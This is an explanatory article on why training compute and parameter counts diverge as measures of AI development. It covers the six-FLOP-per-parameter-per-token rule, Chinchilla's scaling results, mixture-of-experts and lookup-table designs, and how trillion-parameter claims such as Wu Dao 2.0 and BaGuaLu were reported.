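# Training compute and parameter counts as measures of AI development

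## What parameter counts and training compute measure

Parameter count, the usual measure of an AI model's size, is the number of adjustable values in its neural network. Training compute, the usual measure of the effort that went into making the model, is the total number of arithmetic operations computers carry out to set those values. Forecasters extrapolate both numbers. Legislators write compute thresholds, which apply a rule to a model or its developer above a certain amount of training compute, and analysts use compute to compare companies and countries. For a few years around 2020 the two measures rose together, and many writers treated one as a stand-in for the other. They diverge when developers change how much text they train on, or when they build models in which most parameters are inactive at any moment.

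### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through many layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by a grid of stored numbers and adds up the products. The stored numbers are the parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's predictions.

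Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Some sources write "FLOPS" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. Some software also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs. Epoch AI counts them as two, the usual convention in chip specifications.

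Older sources often state compute in petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Pre-training, usually the first and longest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then shapes how the model reasons and responds. The computation used to run the finished model is called inference compute and is not counted in the training total.

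### From parameters and tokens to training compute

For many models, a short calculation gives training compute from the other two quantities. If a layer receives d_in numbers, outputs d_out numbers, and has one parameter for each pair of input and output, it has n = d_in × d_out parameters. To process a token in the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per parameter come to 2n FLOP for the layer.

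The backward pass comes next. The computer compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed; the size of the error is the loss. Reducing the loss requires two further calculations in every layer. One finds how the loss would change with each parameter, which gives the direction in which to adjust it. The other finds how the loss would change with each of the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own adjustments. Each is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass and costs another 2n FLOP. The total comes to 6n per token, as the derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out. The adjustment itself adds little, since developers usually make it once for a large batch of tokens. Summed over all layers and all tokens, this gives the standard rule:

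training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 makes a convenient example, because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published everything the calculation needs. The model has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists GPT-3's training compute in an appendix as 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, calculated from 174.6 billion parameters rather than the rounded 175 billion. It converts this to 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, or about ten years of work for a machine running steadily at one petaFLOP/s. The figure of 300 billion training tokens includes repeats. Training went through the Wikipedia data 3.4 times but covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

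The rule is an approximation that omits part of the computation for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of the passage. Brown and colleagues ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller count for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and its totals range from 1% below the rule's estimate to 10% above it. The count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12 to 20% above the rule's estimate for Meta's Llama 2 models, which use passages of 4,096 tokens, twice the length in GPT-3. Errors of that size hardly matter when the models being compared differ tenfold or more, and the rule remains in use. The European Commission's guidelines on AI models, as reproduced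 in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times the product of the first two numbers.

The calculation also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, which matters more than these corrections. This is true, or nearly true, of dense models, but in a mixture-of-experts model a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so most parameters are idle at any moment. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters used to process one token. Only the active parameters belong in the rule, so a developer can increase the total with little extra computation. If a developer publishes neither parameters nor tokens, an outsider can still estimate compute from the chips,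 the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved.

### How the parameter count became the headline number

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published two years before GPT-3, named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress. It argued that algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It identified the compute used to train a single model as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are, and found that this number had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012.

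With GPT-3, though, parameter count became the main measure of scale. Brown and colleagues stated in their abstract that the model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier dense language model, and their introduction described the field's recent history as a series of rising parameter counts, from 100 million to 17 billion. They trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, plotted test results against size, and put the table of compute totals in an appendix.

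Other writers used parameter counts, which needed no calculation and were easy to compare. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) introduced GPT-3 as the largest known dense language model, over 100 times the size of GPT-2, and reprinted a chart of average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against parameters. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, also gave the model's size first. Participants found it remarkable that new abilities had emerged merely from a larger model and more data.

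There was also a theory behind it. Kaplan and colleagues had found early in 2020 that a language model's loss falls along a power law as parameters increase, provided that data and compute are not holding it back. With N for the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and positions, and N_c for a fitted constant, they wrote:

loss = (N_c / N)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. This gain is small but was remarkably regular, and similar laws held for data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with a growing compute budget should put most of any increase into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues later restated this advice to mean that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

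Developers accordingly made their models larger without using much more training data. Gopher, from DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both trained on roughly as many tokens as GPT-3. This explains why the parameter count worked as well as it did as a measure. If every developer uses about 300 billion tokens, the training compute of dense models is proportional to their parameter counts, so both measures give the same ranking.

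### Chinchilla against Gopher

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that large language models were being trained on too little text for their size. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. In the most direct, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the same compute. For each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text.

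The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73 and 0.27. By the new estimates, a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both parameters and tokens, keeping the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter in practice.

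Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers normally reduce it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took the results of shorter runs from losses measured partway through. The steps were still large at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were and skewed the fitted balance between model size and training data towards larger models. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends as models grow.

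The team then tested the prediction at full scale. They estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget, which they put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The compute column in the table below applies the rule of six to the published sizes and token counts. The last column gives the scores Hoffmann and colleagues reported on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

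| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute by the rule | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | none given |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 60.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.6% |

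Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a broader collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also did better than Megatron-Turing NLG on nearly every task the team could compare, though it had less than a seventh as many parameters.

Other factors may have contributed to Chinchilla's advantage. It used a newer optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter adjustments, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. These changes improved results on their own in small-scale tests. Because Chinchilla trained on more text, its training data was also more likely to include some test passages, so the team put less weight on plain text prediction and more on tests such as MMLU. The comparison also included only two large runs. But a smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. At 10^21 FLOP, the team trained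 a model with 4.74 billion parameters, about the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended, and one with 2.80 billion, and the smaller model performed better.

Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher despite having fewer parameters. The two models used about the same training compute, so a reader comparing compute would also have missed Chinchilla's advantage, but would not have expected Gopher to win by a wide margin.

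The link has since loosened further in practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a model smaller than the ratio recommends for longer, because the finished model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it handles. In *Scaling AI* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn judged that companies were probably doing this. He noted that the top models often had fewer parameters than models from years before, and recommended training compute as the better basis for comparing performance. In 2024, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. It estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than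 60 times GPT-3's. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Parameter counts are still useful to someone who wants to run a model. Total parameters largely determine how much memory the model needs, and active parameters largely determine how much computation it does per token. Forecasters, regulators and analysts comparing the United States with China need to know other things, and which number they should ask for depends on their purpose. Often they have only the number that a company chose to announce.

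## How a model can gain parameters without more computation

Mixture of experts is one of several ways to raise a model's total parameter count with little extra computation. Developers have also used larger lookup tables and copied layers. The added parameters often improve the model, but the gain depends on how the developer trains them.

### Adding experts

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts. Its router is a small grid of parameters that gives each expert a score for the current token. The computer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write this as

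output = sum over the k chosen experts of g_i(h) × E_i(h)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(h) is the output of expert i, and g_i(h) is the weight that the router gives it. If a layer has n experts with p parameters each, it stores n × p parameters and uses k × p of them on a token. Raising n has no effect on k × p.

Kimi K3 is a large current example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Kimi (2026), the company's AI brand, called it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs up to late November 2026, lists none larger. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the active parameters at 104 billion.

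The model's dimensions account for nearly all of the total. K3 has 93 layers, of which 92 contain experts. Each of those has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 for each token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, an expert has two matrices that turn 3,584 numbers into 3,072 and a third that turns 3,072 back into 3,584. The count is then

one expert: 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters

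stored: 33 million × 896 experts × 92 layers ≈ 2.72 trillion

used per token: 33 million × 16 experts × 92 layers ≈ 49 billion

The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that process every token, such as attention and the two shared experts in each layer, which run regardless of what the router selects.

If Moonshot had built K3 with 1,792 experts per layer and still used 16 per token, the model would have had about 5.5 trillion parameters. The router needs 7,168 parameters for each expert in a layer, so it would have grown by about 0.6 billion parameters over the 92 layers. Training on the same text would have taken less than 1% more computation.

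The Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Its total parameter count rose to 688 billion, while its active count stayed at 33 billion. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the 64 experts added to each layer hold roughly 170 billion parameters across all layers, about five times the active count.

Developers choose different ratios, so a ranking by total parameters can differ from one by computation. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max come from Nvidia, and those for the other recent models come from Raschka. The last column shows the result of applying the rule of six to the active parameters.

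| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Training computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 624 billion FLOP |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | 570 billion FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4, largest version | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 294 billion FLOP |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 240 billion FLOP |
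| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | 330 billion FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020, dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% | 1,050 billion FLOP |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has about a third as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 but does more arithmetic per token. GPT-3 does more per token than any of the recent models, including one with 16 times its parameters. Recent models can still take more training compute than GPT-3, because developers now train on much more text. For example, Raschka lists a German-English model with only 3.2 billion active parameters and 26.68 trillion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its training compute comes to about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, over 60% more than GPT-3's.

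### Lookup tables

A model's active parameter count depends on whether the input embedding is included. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters without it and 3.75 billion with it, for a model with 31.75 billion parameters in total. The input embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The computer reads only the current token's row, and reading it takes no multiplication, which is a good reason to leave the table out of a count meant for estimating compute.

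Adding rows to an embedding table adds parameters, but the computer still reads the same number of rows for each input. The input embedding holds a small share of the parameters in most language models, but it can hold nearly all of them in recommender systems, which predict what a user will click, watch or buy. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for training such models at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The models keep a row for every user, video and other item with an identification number, and often for combinations of these, which multiplies the size of the table. To make a prediction, the model fetches the few rows that apply, joins them to other information such as images and sound, and feeds the result to an ordinary neural network.

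Lian and colleagues reported that the table can hold more than 99.99% of the parameters. But the neural network can require ten million times as much computation as the table. They wrote that a lookup in a larger table "would introduce almost no additional computations" if the software is efficient.

In a capacity test on Google's public cloud, Persia ran with up to 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3. The test showed that the system could hold and update an embedding table of that size. Storage was the main burden, since 100 trillion parameters take up at least 200 terabytes at two bytes each. If 99.99% of the parameters were in the table, the neural network had 10 billion, about a seventeenth of GPT-3's size. Comparing Persia's total with a language model's parameter count therefore doesn't show which system took more computation to train.

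Some language models now have large tables as well. Instead of one row per token, these have rows for short runs of tokens, known as n-grams, so that the model can fetch stored numbers for a phrase. Raschka lists three examples from August to November 2026:

- a model from the Chinese company Meituan with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 135 billion of them in n-gram tables
- an experimental Qwen model with 51 billion parameters in such a table, beside a core of 125 billion
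- a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram, DeepSeek's version of a lookup memory, beside a main network of 552 billion

The Qwen table holds 51 billion numbers in about 320 million rows, or roughly 160 numbers per row. The model finds its rows with 16 hash functions, formulas that turn a run of tokens into a row number. If each function picks one row per token, the model reads about 2,500 of the 51 billion numbers for each token.

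Raschka counts the Qwen and Engram tables separately from the rest of the model, but a company could just as accurately include them in the total. The model with Engram would then have 748 billion parameters instead of 552 billion, an increase of 36%, while still using 8 billion to read each prompt token and 16 billion to write each output token.

### Copying layers

A model's parameter count can rise abruptly during training. In *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Alibaba trained a model with 10 trillion parameters in about ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips. The model was a mixture of experts, but the team also saved time and memory by training it in two stages. They first trained a single layer and applied it 48 times in a row, so the model did the arithmetic of a 48-layer network with the parameters of one layer. They then gave each of the 48 positions its own copy of the layer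 and continued training, so that the copies could diverge.

Each expert had two matrices of 1,024 by 9,984, and each layer had 10,240 experts:

one layer: 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 × 10,240 ≈ 209 billion parameters

48 layers: 209 billion × 48 ≈ 10.05 trillion parameters

Copying increased the model's parameter count from about 0.2 trillion to 10 trillion. Lin and colleagues noted that, until training resumes, the large model gives the same outputs as the small one for the same inputs.

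A training step took about 14 seconds before the copying and 180 seconds after it. The arithmetic for each token was the same, but the full model no longer fitted in the chips' own memory, so the computers spent most of the time moving parameters in and out. The team completed 15,000 steps. If the rounded figures are right, they ran about 11,000 with the single shared layer and 4,000 with the full model, so nearly three quarters of the steps took place while the model had about 2% of its final parameters.

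*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists the training compute of M6-10T alongside that of M6-T, which Alibaba had released a few months earlier.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| M6-T | 1 trillion | 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| M6-10T | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP |

M6-10T had ten times as many parameters as M6-T but used the same amount of compute. It also had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, though GPT-3 used, coincidentally, about 57 times as much compute as M6-10T.

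The compute figures for the Alibaba models are rough. Ding and Xiao mark the training time of M6-T as unspecified, and their figures for another model, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, conflict. Their table gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, while their text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Even without their estimate, hardware limits show that M6-10T used much less compute than GPT-3. A V100 has a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 512 of them could perform at most 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in ten days, around a sixth of GPT-3's total. Lin and colleagues wrote that they had gone from M6-T's one trillion parameters to ten trillion without a significant increase in computing resources.

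A developer can also start from a copy of someone else's entire model. Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, took Kimi K3 and trained it further to reason more briefly. Raschka lists the result as a separate model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, like the original, so its size doesn't indicate how much training Fireworks did.

Other developers keep the shared layers and never copy them, which adds computation without adding parameters. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token passes through 106. Inkling 2 Mini, from the same month, has 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but uses some of them three times, for a total of 5.4 billion uses per token. For these models, the distinct active count understates the computation, and the rule of six is correct only if each parameter is counted every time it is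 used.

### Parameters with little training

A parameter counts towards the total whether or not training has made it useful. This matters for mixtures of experts because each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, while attention and the router learn from every token. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) gives each expert's share of the tokens, if the router spreads them evenly, as the number of experts chosen per token divided by the number available. In Kimi K3 that share is 16 out of 896, or one token in 56. With twice as many experts, each would learn from half as much text.

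If a developer kept adding experts without adding text, the typical expert would stay close to its random starting values. At the extreme, the extra parameters would do nothing. A developer could store experts that the router never selects, add table rows for users who do not exist, or copy a layer 48 times and leave the copies unchanged. The parameter count would be correct in each case, and the extra parameters would only require more storage.

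M6-10T continued training after the copying, and its predictions improved, so it was not such a case. But its copies had only about 4,000 steps to diverge.

### What the extra parameters buy

Companies pay to store trillions of parameters, which suggests that the parameters are useful, but early evidence of their value was mixed. Google's 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer (2021) sent each token to a single expert in each expert layer and did well on tests of language understanding. *Towards More Effective and Economic Sparsely-Activated Model* (2021) tried the same routing with different numbers of experts and found no further improvement beyond 32, though the limit was higher when each token used more than one expert. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) observed that researchers in this period enlarged their models by rule of thumb, and that better pre-training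 results did not always carry over to the tasks for which people then adapted the models.

Before building M6-10T, Lin and colleagues tried their method on a dense model of 1.4 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, a score for prediction error in which lower is better, on a set of Wikipedia articles. Given the same training time, the version with copied layers reached 23.6, compared with 26.8 for a model of the same size trained from scratch and 56.8 for one that kept a single shared layer. So the copied parameters became useful. But a conventional model with 350 million parameters scored 16.6, and the copied model needed longer training to match it, at 16.5. On a summarisation test it stayed slightly behind. M6-10T itself predicted its training data better than M6-T after the same number of examples, but Lin and colleagues left open whether it would be better at practical tasks.

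More recent studies have measured the benefit at fixed compute. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models at Amazon with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its design. They then held compute at 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied the sparsity, the share of parameters that are idle on a given token. The predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose to 98.5%, the limit of their data. For comparison, Kimi K3 has a sparsity of about 96%. Within the range they tested, a developer who considered only the amount of computation would choose the highest sparsity.

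The best design became less sparse when Sarkar and colleagues replaced the FLOP budget with a limit on hardware time, five days on four servers of Nvidia B200 chips. Its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest model, which means that it gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so utilisation falls and the cluster processes less text in the time available. Extra parameters may therefore add almost no FLOP but still substantially increase the chip-hours needed. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs changes when the budget is hardware time.

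The benefit of the extra parameters also depends on having enough new text. Jha and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models in pairs, with the same active parameters and number of training tokens, so both models in a pair used the same compute. When all the text was new, the mixture-of-experts models did better. The team then used less text and repeated it to reach the same number of tokens. Repetition began to harm the performance of dense models at about eight repetitions and that of mixture-of-experts models at four. By 32 repetitions, the dense models performed better.

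The damage from repeating training text depended on total parameters rather than active ones. A dense model of 200 million parameters responded to repetition much like models with only 80 million active parameters but totals of 158 and 244 million. A model can still use parameters that are idle most of the time to memorise its training text, so they increase what it can store but also do harm when text runs short. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the problem, and its strongest forms kept the mixture of experts ahead even at 64 repetitions. The largest models in the study had 8.5 billion total parameters, less than 1% of the size of the largest current models, so the thresholds may well be different at that scale.

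The benefit also varies with the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added experts while holding the rest of the design constant. Pre-training loss fell as the number of experts grew. Results also improved on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but got worse beyond a certain number of experts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A lower pre-training loss is therefore weak evidence that extra experts have made a model better at reasoning.

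There is less evidence about how much n-gram tables help. Several developers included them within a few months in 2026, which suggests that they considered the tables worth the memory, but the sizes of the tables do not show how much the models improved.

Developers rarely add idle parameters without making other changes. Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3, had 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters and 3.2 times as many active ones, so Moonshot increased the computation per token by more than the model's size. The company reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. It attributes this gain to the changes in design, training method and data together, and does not say how much came from the larger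 number of experts.

### Memory, hardware and engineering

A total parameter count is most useful for estimating memory. According to Kimi's model card, a summary published with the model, K3 stores its weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes in the more common two-byte format. The low active count does little to reduce the memory needed, because the system may use any of the experts for the next token and has to keep all of them available.

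The total parameter count is therefore a rough guide to who can run a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips with fast connections between them for K3. Nvidia, which sells such hardware, describes Qwen3.8-Max as needing data-centre-scale equipment. Anyone may download these models, but only an organisation with access to a large cluster can run them as their developers intend. The total is also easy to check for an open-weight model, because anyone with the files can count the parameters exactly.

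A very large model that works is also evidence of engineering skill. Its developers must divide it among many chips, keep the chips from waiting for one another, and stop the router from overloading some experts while neglecting others. Moonshot named routing and optimisation as major challenges at K3's level of sparsity and developed a new method for balancing the experts. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes how the research institute Ai2 redesigned its training software to take mixtures of experts into the trillion-parameter range without losing efficiency. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* reports that designs with a million experts remain impractical in industry because moving the weights, searching for the right experts and running many tiny multiplications all take too long.

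Lin and colleagues presented M6-10T as an advance in training efficiency and a first step towards finding out what models of its size could do. In a trial with a 78-billion-parameter model on eight chips, they cut the time for a training step from 89 seconds to 45 by keeping half the layers in the chips' memory instead of moving all of them out.

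## How large parameter counts were announced and reported

Laboratories announced several models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021 and 2022, and journalists often treated the counts as measures of ability. Google announced the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer in January 2021. *Trillions of Parameters*, an article on that year's models, describes it as the first published work to pass a trillion. Two Chinese projects, Wu Dao 2.0 and BaGuaLu, then drew attention with higher counts. These were apparently correct, but they gave little indication of how much training the models had received or how well they worked. A rumour from the same period that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was false.

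### Wu Dao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit backed by China's science ministry and the Beijing government, announced Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June 2021. It said the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than the Switch Transformer. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the work, called it the largest model in the world, according to AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021).

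English-language news reports described Wu Dao as a single system that could do a wide range of tasks. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* said Wu Dao could write essays and poems, caption photographs, create images and predict the shapes of proteins. It also said the model had been "trained on 1.75 trillion parameters", which confuses the parameters with the text and images used to set them.

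Ding and Xiao later found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models. The table gives Ding and Xiao's parameter counts for four of these models. The source for the protein model is Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, which doesn't give the model's size.

| Task | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English text | Wen Yuan 2.0 | 11 billion (dense) and 198 billion (mixture of experts) |
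| Matching images with text | WenLan 2.0 | 5.3 billion |
| Creating images from descriptions | CogView | 4 billion |
| Text and images together | M6 | 100 billion (mixture of experts) |
| Predicting protein structures | Wen Su | not given |

Some of the best evidence of quality at the launch came from these smaller models. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported that the academy said its "sub-models" had beaten American systems on several tests. One was CogView, which the academy said had outperformed OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Du gives DALL-E's size as 13 billion parameters, which makes CogView the smaller of the two. A reader who saw only the headlines would probably have credited the result to a model over 400 times larger than CogView.

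The 1.75-trillion-parameter model existed, but Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes it, so its abilities are hard to assess. The most useful description comes from its builders, Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), who wrote a year later, in 2022, that they had added 480 experts to a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters.

Those three numbers are enough for an estimate of the active parameters. Suppose that the group made the change in the usual way, by replacing each feed-forward network in the dense model with 480 networks of the same size. Then

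shared parameters + 1 set of feed-forward networks ≈ 4.8 billion

shared parameters + 480 sets of feed-forward networks ≈ 1,750 billion

The difference is 479 sets with about 1,745 billion parameters in total, or 3.6 billion per set. That leaves 1.2 billion shared parameters. A token would use 4.8 billion parameters if the router chose one expert in each layer, and 8.4 billion if it chose two. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, so it does roughly 20 to 36 times as much computation per token as this model, which newspapers called ten times larger than GPT-3.

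The total training compute is unknown because the group did not publish the number of training tokens. If it had used 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, training would have taken 3 to 5% of GPT-3's compute.

Several journalists inferred quality from size. In *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist than OpenAI*, Mott noted that the American models used fewer parameters for similar tasks, "which means WuDao 2.0 is likely better at those tasks", but later cautioned that the raw numbers might not reflect the model's performance. Reason's *Amazing New Chinese A.I.-Powered Language Model Wu Dao 2.0 Unveiled* described the model in its subheading, without any such caution, as "ten times more powerful than the current U.S. effort". Neither article cited a test comparing the 1.75-trillion-parameter model with GPT-3.

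Engadget and VentureBeat both mentioned FastMoE, the academy's software for training mixtures of experts, and compared it with Google's system. Both presented it as a way to train a huge model on ordinary hardware, but neither mentioned that such a model leaves most of its parameters unused on any given token. Engadget attributed Wu Dao's range of abilities to "all that computing power". Du, writing on the day of the launch, was more careful and warned readers that the numbers did not fully describe the model.

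In December 2021 the Tsinghua group that built Wu Dao began planning its next large language model, GLM-130B, a dense model with 130 billion parameters. It had less than a thirteenth as many parameters as Wu Dao but, by the estimate above, used at least 15 times as much computation per token. GLM-130B scored 44.8% on the MMLU exam questions, slightly better than GPT-3's 43.9%. The group explained that mixtures of experts perform worse than dense models of the same scale, but it still hoped to extend GLM-130B to trillions of parameters by adding experts.

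### BaGuaLu

The largest parameter count came from a supercomputing project. In April 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government, presented *BaGuaLu: Targeting Brain Scale Pretrained Models with over 37 Million Cores*. The paper describes software for training mixture-of-experts models on China's New Generation Sunway supercomputer. The largest model configuration it reports has 174 trillion parameters, almost a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

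The paper's tables show how the team reached that number. The configuration has only 3 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, but each layer contains 96,000 experts. An expert has one matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 73,728 and another that turns them back into 4,096:

one expert: 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 604 million parameters

one layer: 604 million × 96,000 ≈ 58 trillion parameters

three layers: 58 trillion × 3 ≈ 174 trillion parameters

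If the router sends each token to one expert per layer, the token uses three experts with a total of 1.8 billion parameters. Standard attention would add about 0.2 billion. Each token would then use about 2 billion parameters, or one in every 87,000 in the model. This active count is close to the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

For this configuration, the paper reports training speed. A speed test needs only enough training steps to time them reliably, and it doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful. As a check that the software trains a model correctly, the team published a loss curve over 500 iterations for a smaller version with 1.93 trillion parameters. By comparison, Alibaba's M6-10T ran for 15,000 iterations.

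In a full training run, each expert would have had too little text to learn from, a problem that affects all very sparse models. If the team had trained the 174-trillion-parameter version on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, and routed them evenly, each expert would have received about 3.1 million tokens to train 604 million parameters, or one token for every 193 parameters. The run would have taken about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1% of GPT-3's training compute.

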